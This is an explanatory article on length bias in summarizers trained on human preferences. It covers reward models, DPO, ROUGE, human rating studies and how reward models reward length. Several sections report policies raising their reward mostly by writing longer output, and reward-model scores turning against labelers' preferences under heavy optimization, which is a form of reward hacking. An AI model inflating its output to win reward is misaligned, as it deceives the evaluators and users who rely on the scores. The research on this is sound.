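# Length, compression and real quality gains in summarizers trained on human preferences

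## What is a preference-trained summarizer, and why does length complicate judging it?

An automatic summarizer is a program that shortens a text while keeping what matters in it. Most summarizers today are language models, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually train such a model to imitate summaries that people wrote, using many texts paired with their summaries. In preference training, they add a stage in which people compare two summaries of the same text and say which is better. The developers then adjust the model to write more summaries like the ones people choose.

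Summarizers trained on human preferences usually beat those trained only by imitation in side-by-side ratings, but they also tend to write more. A longer summary has room for more of the source, so a win can reflect better summarizing, extra words, or both, and the comparison alone does not show which. The problem is older than preference training. *Evaluating sentence compression* (Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch, 2011) looked at programs that shorten single sentences and found that a perceived improvement was often a side effect of longer output. The problem has persisted. *Not too long do read* (2025) had recent language models write very short summaries of scientific papers, and every model except Google's Gemma 3 significantly overshot the intended length.

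### How the training works

The method was developed in two OpenAI projects. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to summaries among other tasks, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) repeated it with larger models and much closer supervision of the raters.

The 2020 team began with a language model trained on large amounts of general text and fine-tuned it on the TL;DR dataset, which contains 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who wrote it. They kept only posts whose summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. This fine-tuning adjusts the model to give high probability to each token of the human-written summary. The resulting model, the supervised baseline, imitates careless summaries as well as good ones because its training doesn't distinguish between them.

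The team then collected nearly 65,000 comparisons. For each one, they drew two summaries of the same post from a pool that included the original human summaries and summaries by current and earlier models, and asked a paid labeler to choose the better one. Labelers first wrote down what they understood from each summary without seeing the post. Then they compared the two and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. The judgement is hard, and labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

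With these choices the team trained a reward model, a copy of the baseline with an added layer that turns a post and a summary into a single score. Its training minimizes a pairwise loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here *x* is the post, *y_w* the summary the labeler chose, *y_l* the one they rejected, *r* the score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the chosen summary scores one point higher, the reward model gives that choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Lowering the average loss therefore raises the scores of summaries with features that are more common in chosen summaries than in rejected ones.

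The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and shifts toward outputs that earned more. The model in training at this stage goes by the name of the policy, and it starts as a copy of the supervised baseline. It writes a complete summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the policy. The full reward contains a penalty for drifting from the baseline:

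$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how probable the summary is under the policy with how probable it was under the baseline, and β sets how heavily the difference is penalized. With β at 0.05, the value in the main 2020 runs, a summary that has become 100 times as probable as before loses about 0.23 points. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments, and does so poorly for text unlike its training data. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty step by step, summaries improved at first. With further optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

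Neither formula includes length, but length affects training through the labelers' choices. If labelers pick the longer summary more often, for good reasons or bad, longer summaries can earn higher scores and the policy learns to write them. OpenAI reported that its labelers did favor longer summaries and that its 2020 models settled at the longest length allowed.

Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the log-ratio in the penalty above, multiplied by β, can serve as the score *r*. Substituting it into the pairwise loss allows the policy to be trained directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers DPO and three related methods alongside the older approach. Lambert (2025),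 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places all of these within one of the three main stages that now follow a language model's initial training, and lists length bias among the difficulties. Dropping the reward model does not remove length bias. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found only a small length gap in the TL;DR comparisons, where preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. Their DPO model still wrote summaries far longer than either average.

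### Measuring a summary

Results are usually reported as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one system's summary beats another's. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) formally defines it as the average, over all inputs, of a quantity that equals 1 when a given judge rates the first system's output higher and 0 otherwise. Readers therefore need to know the opponent and the judge to interpret a win rate. Because a narrow win counts as much as a large one, a small but consistent advantage, such as one more fact in every summary, can produce a lopsided win rate.

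Three further measures describe the summary. Napoles and colleagues define compression rate as the summary's length as a percentage of the source's length, so a lower rate means a shorter summary. Coverage is how much of the source's important content the summary conveys. OpenAI's labelers rated it from 1 (nothing relevant) to 7 (everything needed to understand the situation). Density is how much content the summary carries per word. *From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) approximates it by counting entities, such as people and places, per token.

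Suppose someone writes a 200-word post about a roommate, and that ten facts in it matter to a reader who might give advice. Here is a summary in 25 words:

> My roommate lost his job and owes two months' rent. We share the lease, and our landlord threatens eviction. Should I keep covering for him?

And here is one in 45:

> My roommate, an old friend, lost his job and owes two months' rent. We are both on the lease, and our landlord is threatening eviction. I have been covering for him, but my savings are nearly gone. Should I keep paying?

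The short summary includes six of the ten facts: the lost job, the debt, the joint lease, the threat of eviction, the writer's payments so far and the question. The long summary adds the friendship and the dwindling savings. Both leave out that the lease ends in August and that the roommate has an interview next week.

| | 25 words | 45 words |
|---|---|---|
| Compression rate | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Coverage (of ten facts) | 60% | 80% |
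| Density (facts per word) | 0.24 | 0.18 |

So the long summary covers more but is less dense. Its twenty extra words add two facts, far fewer per word than the first twenty-five. Yet one of those facts, the savings, could easily change the advice.

These terms have other meanings in the research literature. In *Newsroom* (2018), a dataset of news summaries, coverage is the fraction of a summary's words that belong to fragments copied from the article, and density is the average length of the copied fragment to which each word belongs. A ten-word summary with copied runs of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of 2.5. The dataset's compression ratio is also the inverse of the one used here. It is source length divided by summary length, or 8 for the 25-word summary above.

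Length bias is harder to define. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a paper on machine translation, defines a scorer as biased if the gap between the average score it gives outputs of a certain length and their true quality changes with length. This works fairly well for translation, because the source largely determines how much the output should contain. The source doesn't determine this for a summary, so people can disagree about a summary's true quality because they disagree about how much it should include. For summaries, a workable definition of length bias is a preference for longer text beyond what its additional content justifies. A rater who prefers the 45-word summary above may be right. It would be length bias if the rater preferred a version of the 25-word summary that had been padded to 45 words without adding a fact or making it clearer.

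*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses mathematics to test how length affects a reward model's score. A correct answer stays correct whether it is terse or runs to hundreds of words, so any change in the score can be attributed to length. The effect is harder to isolate in summaries, which can be padded without changing their content but almost always lose content when cut below a certain point.

### Three ways to win a comparison

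Readers can prefer one summary to another of the same length because its content is more important, or because it is clearer and more accurate. They can also prefer a summary because it is longer. Discussions of length tend to overlook a third possible reason, which is that summarizers compress text differently. One might fill fifty words by copying two or three whole sentences, while another rewords and combines fragments of ten sentences in the same space.

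Even a single sentence can be shortened well in several ways. Napoles and colleagues print three acceptable shortenings, by different people, of a 31-word sentence about an indictment for sending bombs by mail. All three are 17 or 18 words long, but one keeps the detail that the bombs went to California, another keeps the bomb parts, and the third keeps the ten counts of the indictment. Which is best depends on what the reader needs.

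Preference training can push a model strongly toward one style. In the 2019 OpenAI project, the policies trained with 60,000 comparisons, starting from a model without supervised fine-tuning, became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/DM, a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The team cut the summaries shown to labelers at a line break between the 55th and 75th token, which limited how much length could affect the outcome. Labelers preferred the copiers to the supervised baseline in 97% of TL;DR comparisons and 80% of CNN/DM ones. Part of this preference reflected better accuracy. In a check of 30 TL;DR summaries from each model, 26 of the copier's contained only statements that the post supported, compared with 8 of the baseline's. But labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to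 the trained model's output, and the team suspected that some were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

Dense summaries have limits too. Adams and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite summaries of 100 news articles four times, adding entities each time while staying at about 70 tokens. Average density rose from 0.089 to 0.167 entities per token. Four of the researchers then picked their favourites. The least dense version got 8% of first-place votes and the densest 16%, with the rest going to the three in between. Agreement among the four was low, so the exact optimum is uncertain, but adding entities stopped helping at some point. A higher density in the table above therefore doesn't by itself mean a better summary.

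Raters sometimes like copied and reworded summaries equally. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) compared summaries by freelance writers with those of Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model. They averaged 53 and 52 words, respectively. The model copied far more. On average, a word in its summaries belonged to a copied run of about 12 words, compared with about 2 for the writers. Raters as a group liked both equally, though individuals differed a good deal. One rater, who had also written heavily reworded summaries for the study, preferred the model's copying 57% of the time.

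Fixing the length of summaries doesn't fully isolate their quality. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), for instance, kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and told the models to write 100 words. This largely prevents summaries from winning because of their length, but it doesn't show whether raters preferred better content or just liked copied or tightly packed prose.

### When the longer summary is better

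Correcting for length when judging a summary is difficult because the extra words can carry content. Hu and colleagues split the quality of an answer into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information, which generally grows with length. When they repeated the same answer three times, adding words but no information, its win rate with GPT-4 as judge fell below that of the original. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. This shows that a judge can favour longer text because of its content, but the result does not transfer directly to summaries, since these were answers to general instructions that did not ask for brevity.

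Summaries are supposed to be short, but someone has to choose how short. OpenAI's instructions gave labelers six things to consider, roughly in order of weight, and "concise" came fifth, after essence, clarity, accuracy and purpose. A labeler who chose the 45-word summary of the roommate post over the 25-word one would have been following the instructions. Someone who wanted a line for a phone notification would have chosen the shorter one. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this when they call target length "implicitly part of the summarization task".

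Napoles and colleagues propose a strict rule for such cases, under which one system beats another only if it does better at the same compression rate or at least as well with shorter output. When they reran a published comparison of two sentence-compression systems at matched rates, the system that had trailed came out slightly ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant. The rule guards well against wins that come only from longer output. But it doesn't cover cases where the longer output is better, as with the two roommate summaries, and that is the usual situation with preference-trained summarizers.

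How much of these summarizers' advantage over supervised baselines comes from better summarizing, and how much from more words or a different kind of compression? Would the published conclusions hold under the length rules researchers once used to compare summarizers?

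## Do people and word-overlap scores favour longer summaries?

People and word-overlap scores mostly favour longer summaries. For news articles, scores that count the words a summary shares with a reference tend to rise with summary length, up to about 100 words. Part of that rise persists even when researchers pair each summary with the wrong reference. People rate longer summaries as more informative and often prefer them overall, though they may also find them less concise. Longer summaries usually contain more information, so it is hard to tell how much of this is bias.

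### Shortened sentences

Napoles and colleagues used their own version of a leading compression program, which deletes words, to shorten 250 sentences to a range of lengths. People gave each shortened sentence two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how much of the meaning it kept and one for grammar. Both ratings fell linearly as the sentences got shorter.

The program might have caused the drop in ratings, since every deletion is another chance to make a mistake. So the researchers also shortened 50 sentences by hand, to between under 10% and 100% of their original length. Ratings of these fell too, most steeply below about 40% of the original length. People can shorten a sentence somewhat with little harm, but further cuts start to remove meaning.

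In these experiments, a difference of 5 percentage points in compression rate could change a rating by as much as 0.1 points. That is enough to matter in a close comparison. Napoles and colleagues reran one between a system by Clarke and Lapata and an older one by McDonald, using 100 sentences and giving both systems the same compression rate:

| | Compression rate | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
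| Clarke and Lapata, as published | 78.4% | 3.76 | 3.53 |
| McDonald, as published | 68.5% | 3.50 | 3.17 |
| Clarke and Lapata, rerun | 64.1% | 3.83 | 3.66 |
| McDonald, rerun | 64.2% | 3.94 | 3.87 |

In the published version, Clarke and Lapata's system led McDonald's by 0.26 points on meaning and 0.36 on grammar, but its output was ten percentage points longer. Ratings rise by up to 0.1 points for every five percentage points of length, so length could account for up to 0.2 points of each lead. McDonald's system scored higher in the rerun, but the difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't show that McDonald's system is better. The rerun does show that the published ratings were weak evidence for Clarke and Lapata's system.

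The table also shows how much ratings depend on the judges. McDonald's ratings rose by 0.44 and 0.70 points between the two evaluations, which used the same model but different judges. That change is far larger than the effect of a few points of compression, so ratings from separate studies can't show which system is better, even at equal length.

A system can keep its lead when lengths match. In a 2009 paper, Cohn and Lapata's system produced output about 15 percentage points longer than that of McDonald's system. When they shortened it to match, their system still did significantly better on automatic measures.

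Because of these results, Napoles and colleagues require a system to win at the same compression rate, or at least match its rival with shorter output. The rule doesn't cover cases where the better output is also longer. For these, they suggest running each system at several compression rates, holding its output to the length of the human-written version, or comparing its ratings with those of hand-shortened sentences at the same rate. The last approach allows comparisons between systems whose outputs differ in length, because it measures each against what a person could do in the same space. However, it needs a reliable curve of human performance, and 50 sentences give only a rough one.

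### Why ROUGE rewards extra words

Until about 2015, researchers usually compared summarizers at a fixed length, a practice that probably came from the DUC shared tasks. The usual score was ROUGE recall, the share of the reference's words that also appear in the summary. Neural summarizers then began to produce summaries without a fixed length. Recall almost always rises with length, so researchers switched to ROUGE F1, which also takes into account precision, the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference, and which they expected to penalize excess length.

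It does so only weakly. Suppose a summary has *s* words, its reference has *r*, and they have *m* words in common. Recall is then *m/r*, precision is *m/s*, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{s + r}$$

Adding a word to a summary adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, if the word matches one in the reference, 2 to the numerator. F1 therefore rises on average whenever the chance of a match is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, which is typical for good systems on CNN/DM, a chance of more than one in five is enough to raise the expected score, so F1 can rise even when most of the added words don't match.

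Schumann, Mou and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction*, measured how length affects scores on a headline-writing task, where the input is a sentence of about 30 words and the reference headline has about eight. A common baseline copies the first eight words of the input. When they extended it to about 18, its ROUGE-1 F1 score, which measures single-word overlap, rose by 4.2 points out of 100. The baseline was no better at choosing words, and its headlines were now more than twice as long as the references.

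A gain of that size can be mistaken for progress. Two earlier systems, which wrote about 15 words per headline, scored 23.2 and 24.7 in this test, against 21.4 for the eight-word baseline. But a baseline that copied the first half of each sentence, making its headlines about as long as theirs, beat both with 25.0. Schumann and colleagues' system scored higher than this longer baseline, at 25.6 or 27.1 depending on its training data. They recommend that researchers report average output length and compare only systems in the same length bracket.

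The main study of whole articles is *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019). It varied the output length of four summarizers on CNN/DM, including one that picked sentences at random. As length increased, all four systems' F1 scores rose steeply and then declined gently, and no system did best above 100 words. The study then compared 16 systems, most of them from recent papers, whose summaries averaged between 43 and 85 words, a range in which longer summaries still score higher. Over that range, the F1 score of random selection rose from 0.245 to 0.296, or about five points on the 100-point scale.

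Dividing the score by the number of words would be a poor correction, because the relationship isn't a straight line. Sun and colleagues instead divided each system's F1 by the F1 of random selection at the same average length. A normalized score of 1.40 means that a system does 40% better than random sentences would. Some of their results changed considerably:

| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Normalized |
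|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 1.351 |
| Pointer-Generator with coverage (neural) | 62 | 0.392 | 1.403 |
| TextRank, up to 70 words | 71 | 0.363 | 1.259 |
| TextRank, up to 50 words | 50 | 0.345 | 1.331 |
| Latent extractive model | 82 | 0.409 | 1.384 |
| The same model, with sentences compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 1.473 |
| Bottom-up model | 55 | 0.412 | 1.517 |

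The neural Pointer-Generator looked worse on the plain score than copying an article's first three sentences, but better after the score was normalized for length. Compressing the latent extractive model's sentences had seemed to damage it, but the compressed version ranked third of the 16 systems after normalization. The bottom-up model and a close variant took the first two places on both measures, so length doesn't explain their success.

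Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may favour short summaries, because a short summary can more easily beat equally short random text by a large percentage. This may partly explain the compressed model's rise to third place. Across the 16 systems, though, the normalized score still had a slight positive correlation with length (0.21, down from 0.50 for plain F1).

### How much of the gain is bias?

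A longer summary may share more words with the reference because it covers more of the right content. In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) tried to separate this effect from a bias towards length itself. They used 14 automatic metrics to score summaries by three models on CNN/DM, how-to articles and a large collection of Reddit posts with TL;DR summaries. To isolate the effect of summary length, they grouped the texts by source and reference length. They then shuffled the summaries so that each was scored against the reference for a different text. A long summary of the wrong article has no more relevant content than a short one, so any advantage must come from length.

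Before shuffling, moving a summary up by ten percentiles in length raised its predicted ROUGE-1 score by 0.72 points on CNN/DM, 1.43 on the how-to articles and 0.32 on Reddit. After shuffling, the gains were 0.46, 0.86 and 0.30. These are about three-fifths of the original gains on the first two datasets and nearly all of the gain on Reddit, but those ratios probably overstate how much of the effect is due to bias. Shuffled pairs start from a lower F1, and by the formula above, an extra word can raise a low F1 with a smaller chance of matching.

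The bias isn't universal. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings instead of counting shared words, fell with length on all three shuffled datasets. But Sun and colleagues had used other meaning-based measures to compare the openings of articles with reference summaries, and similarity rose with length up to about 100 words in all five comparisons.

Guo and Vosoughi also built a correction that estimates what a summary would have scored at the length of its reference and removes some fraction of the difference. They checked the corrected scores against human ratings of 14 summarizers. On average, agreement improved most when they removed only a quarter of the estimated length effect. This suggests that some of the effect reflects real quality, although the human ratings were for coherence, which is a poor measure of coverage. Sun and colleagues' normalization did less well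 in the same test and reduced agreement for five of the 14 metrics.

Length still affects how new systems score. *ThreadSumm* (2026) presents a method for summarizing online discussions whose summaries averaged 169 words, against 117 for the closest competitor. The method led by 3.7 points on ROUGE-1, but the lead shrank to 1.6 points when the researchers limited the two systems' summaries to similar lengths, averaging 73 and 78 words. A small lead on SummaC, a measure of factual consistency, became a deficit of 3.1 points. On QAGS, which measures consistency by comparing answers to questions about the text, the method kept 5.8 points of a 7.8-point lead. Length therefore explained some of the method's advantage, but how much depended on the metric.

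### What human raters reward

People's ratings can follow summary length as closely as word-overlap scores do. In a pilot study, Sun and colleagues had online workers rate six systems' summaries of 60 news articles on scales from 1 to 7. The systems' average summary lengths ranged from 31 to 79 words. The correlation between a system's average summary length and its informativeness rating was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

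Six systems are few, and they differed in more than length. A second test therefore used the openings of articles, cut at the end of a sentence to stay within a limit of between 50 and 110 words:

| Average words | Informativeness | Freedom from verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 4.13 | 4.58 |
| 53 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
| 75 | 4.94 | 4.42 |
| 93 | 5.22 | 4.32 |

The paper concludes that people find short summaries less verbose but consider longer ones better overall. The ratings only partly support this. The shortest summaries did best on verbosity, but the other three show no steady trend. Informativeness ratings do rise with length, but this needn't involve any bias, because each longer opening includes all of the shorter one and so contains more information.

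Sun and colleagues also normalized the human ratings by dividing them by the informativeness rating of an opening of the same length. This moved the system with the shortest summaries from last place on informativeness to first, and the three-sentence opening from first to near the bottom. But the three-sentence opening scored 0.67, when it should have scored about 1 because it was being compared with openings of its own length. The two groups of workers had evidently used the scale differently, one judging against the article and the other against a reference summary. The new ranking is therefore too rough to rely on, though it shows that a correction can change the results a lot.

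Asking raters smaller questions can make their ratings less impressionistic. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) broke each reference summary into single facts and asked raters whether the summary being rated contained each one. A summary's score is the share of the reference's facts that it conveys. Their benchmark, RoSE, has about 22,000 summaries rated this way. Agreement between raters was fairly high, at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

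The basic score favours length in a straightforward way, since a longer summary has more room for facts and loses nothing for irrelevant ones. Liu and colleagues therefore also report a normalized version:

$$\tilde{f} = f \cdot e^{\min\left(0,\; \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)}$$

Here *f* is the basic score, |*s*| and |*r*| are the lengths of the summary and the reference, and α sets how mild the penalty is. A summary no longer than the reference keeps its full score. With α at 2, the value for CNN/DM, a summary 40% longer than the reference keeps 82% of its score.

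On CNN/DM, summaries from the GSum system conveyed 44.5% of the facts in 78 words on average, while those from GLOBAL conveyed 36.4% in 56 words. Normalization cut this eight-point gap to 0.8 points. GLOBAL rose from last of 12 systems to fifth, and BRIO, whose summaries were slightly shorter than CTRLSum's, replaced CTRLSum in first place. On SamSum, a dataset of chat conversations, the penalty was much heavier (α was 0.5) and could reverse a large lead. One system conveyed 47.7% of the facts and another 38.4%, but their normalized scores were 33.0 and 33.4.

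The two scores show how much a ranking depends on the decision to penalize length, but the normalized scores shouldn't be taken as the true ranking. The researchers chose each α to remove the correlation between length and score, which treats any advantage of longer summaries as undeserved. If some summarizers write more because there is more worth saying, the penalty also removes the advantage they deserve.

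Liu and colleagues then collected ordinary 1-to-5 ratings for the same 12 systems on 100 articles, in three ways. Some raters saw only the summary and had to imagine the article. Others saw the article, or the reference summary instead. The table gives the correlation of each kind of rating with length, first across the systems' averages and then across the individual summaries of an article:

| What raters judged | Across systems | Across summaries |
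|---|---|---|
| The summary alone | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| The summary against the article | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| The summary against the reference | −0.55 | −0.11 |
| Single facts, normalized for length | −0.30 | −0.01 |

The low figures in the last row partly reflect how the researchers chose α. The first two rows are more revealing, and suggest that reading the article changed raters' opinions less than one would hope. Raters who hadn't seen the article preferred the longer summary almost as strongly as raters who had, even though they couldn't know whether it covered more of what mattered. The two sets of ratings also ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. In a small check on four raters, a rater's score for a summary with the article was easier to predict from that rater's own score without it than from the scores of others who had read it.

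This matters for preference training because OpenAI's labelers also judged summaries against the source post. But length can't explain everything raters like. In the same study, GPT-3 and an older supervised model, BART, both averaged 69.5 words. Raters who could see the article gave GPT-3 3.76 and BART 3.52, although GPT-3 conveyed only 27% of the reference's facts and BART 37%. This version of GPT-3 was trained partly on outputs that people rated highly. Raters may have liked its style, or it may have included good content that the references lacked.

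The reference summaries were the shortest, at 55 words, and got the lowest ratings (2.94). That doesn't mean people generally dislike human summaries, since an overall preference can hide differences on specific qualities. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), raters scored references and summaries by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, separately on several qualities. The human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. They trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude only on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points.

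### When raters score brevity separately

Several recent studies measure completeness and conciseness separately, and longer summaries then lose some of their advantage. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that varied summary length within a single model by scaling the internal signals that control it. Raters found the shorter summaries more concise but slightly less informative than the longer ones. Some of the longer summaries had just added redundant material from the source.

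Doctors make a similar trade-off between completeness and conciseness. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study from a Dutch hospital, the physicians' summaries averaged 204 words and the AI's averaged 124. The physicians' summaries had median scores of 5.0 for completeness and 4.5 for conciseness, while the AI's had 4.5 and 5.0. Both had a median total of 14 out of 15. Because conciseness counted as much as completeness, the extra 80 words gave the physicians' summaries no advantage in the median total.

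Readers may put completeness first when the criteria have no fixed weights. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, 92% of clinicians agreed that summaries written by colleagues contained nothing superfluous, compared with 41% for the AI's. But the AI's summaries left out less of the important information, and more clinicians would have accepted them for use without edits. Putting completeness first is reasonable in medicine, where omitting an allergy can do more harm than including an unnecessary sentence.

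None of these studies changes the length of the weaker text while leaving the better one unchanged. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal texts, such as memos, research and some summaries, at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared them. The lawyers chose the better text 67% of the time, but it was almost always the longer one too, so they might have been choosing on length.

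To find out, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker text to be longer than the better one, by about the same margin as it had been shorter. If the better text had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version would have about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs, all of which they had already seen in their original form. The better text's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

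The researchers split these figures with a simple model. It assumes that quality, *Q*, helps the better text equally in both rounds, and that the length effect, *L*, just changes sign:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so about two-thirds of the original advantage is associated with length. The share left for other qualities could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%. The rewriting may also have added useful analysis, in which case some of the apparent length effect is due to content.

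The size of the difference in length seemed to matter little. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the better text 64% of the time when the difference was small and 66% when it was largest. They may have responded to which text was longer, with little regard for how much longer. If readers of short summaries do the same, even a modest difference in length could noticeably shift a win rate. But these legal documents could differ by hundreds of words, and nobody has run the same experiment on summaries of Reddit posts.

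### Different summaries of the same length

The 2019 OpenAI project kept its models' summaries to nearly the same length, and labelers still strongly preferred the "smart copier" to the supervised baseline. But copying the first three sentences of the source, which takes no training, beat the baseline just as often on TL;DR (97% of comparisons) and more often on CNN/DM (89%, compared with 80% for the smart copier). Beating the baseline therefore required little skill at choosing content.

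Ziegler and colleagues also applied preference training to the supervised baseline. The resulting model reworded far more, copying whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/DM. Labelers preferred the copying model in 80% of comparisons on TL;DR and 74% on CNN/DM, probably in part because it was more accurate. In samples of 30 summaries, 26 of the copying model's were accurate on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/DM, compared with 11 and 20 of the rewording model's. The labelers' instructions were to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying.

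The copier also beat the human-written references in 96% of comparisons on TL;DR and 84% on CNN/DM, but accuracy is a less convincing explanation for this result. The researchers saw it as a sign that labelers weren't judging the quality they had in mind. Length may also have played a part, because the references didn't come from a model and could be much shorter. In one of the paper's examples, about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the reference has 27 words and the copier's summary has 50.

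The systems ranked differently on ROUGE. Averaged over three versions of the score, the copier did worse than the supervised baseline on both datasets (11.2 against 11.9 on TL;DR and 28.7 against 31.1 on CNN/DM), and the rewording model did best. People and overlap scores may both favour longer summaries, but they can favour opposite ways of using the extra length. Human preferences and overlap scores still differ in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026), which tests a method that builds a summary from sentences in several drafts. In 100 comparisons on CNN/DM, raters preferred its summaries 61 times and ordinary ones 26 times. They also found its summaries more concise, although these overlapped less with the references.

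Good rewording can make a summary more popular by replacing padding with information at the same length. Adams and colleagues had GPT-4 write a deliberately wordy summary, with fillers such as "this article discusses", and then rewrite it repeatedly to fit in more entities without changing the length. The first version, which was close to a padded summary, was the least popular of the five. The second, which replaced some of the filler with facts, got the most first-place votes, at 31%, and the third and fourth got 23% each.

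The denser versions also copied less, merged more sentences from the article and drew more on its middle and end. In 2019, that kind of rewriting had made summaries less accurate. GPT-4 seems to have avoided this, although the evidence is that it gave its own summaries near-perfect scores for being supported by the article.

Raters didn't always prefer summaries with more facts. One summary reported a cyberattack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde. The next version added that the network reaches 260 million homes, but to fit this in, it combined the attack and the director who confirmed it into one awkward phrase. Raters preferred the earlier version. But in a football story, they liked the added names of the goalscorers, because the goals were relevant and the sentences still read well.

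The median choice was the third version, with about 0.15 entities per token. The human-written references had the same density, while GPT-4's summaries had only 0.12 when the researchers simply asked for a very short summary. Up to that 0.15 density, a summarizer could give these readers more of what they like in longer summaries without using more words.

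## How far do reward models reward length?

Reward models can favor length more than people do. In tests on question answering and conversation, longer output accounted for most of the reward that policies gained on two of three tasks. Reward models for summaries follow length less closely, and only slightly more closely than people's judgments do. But reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference for length into much longer output. Several training methods limit length, and in one test on TL;DR this caused no significant loss in win rate.

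### Longer answers, higher rewards

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models and policies on three tasks, none of them summarization. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to open-ended questions. Stack uses technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD consists of conversations in which a language model wrote one reply when prompted to be helpful and another when prompted to be unhelpful. The first counted as preferred without anyone judging the replies.

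The policies started as supervised baselines with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and were then trained with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model picks the preferred answer | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
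| Average tokens, baseline | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain within bands | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The preference data favors longer outputs only modestly, but the reward models' scores follow length closely. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between reward and length among eight outputs for the same input, so it can't be explained by some questions needing longer answers than others.

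To see how much of the gain came from length, they grouped outputs by length into bands 20 tokens wide. They measured how much the average reward rose from the baseline to the trained policy within each band, then averaged these rises, weighting each band by its number of outputs. This average estimates how much the reward would have risen without a shift to longer answers. On WebGPT, almost the whole gain came from that shift.

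The 2% figure is not very reliable, because so few WebGPT answers after PPO were as short as the baseline's that most length bands had little to compare. The team repeated the training with three times the penalty for drifting from the baseline, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain within length bands was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD, so length still explained most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

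Stack may be the exception because its baseline answers were already close to the maximum length, which left the policy little room to lengthen them. OpenAI's summarizers also had a tight length limit, so their gain in reward may also have come less from length than the WebGPT result suggests. These figures measure reward, though, and longer answers may deserve some of the extra reward they get.

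### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly *L* tokens. They set *L* at 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, all above the baseline's average. Language models prompted to stand in for human raters then compared the results with the baseline's answers. The table gives win rates, with average tokens in brackets:

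| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same, without the drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
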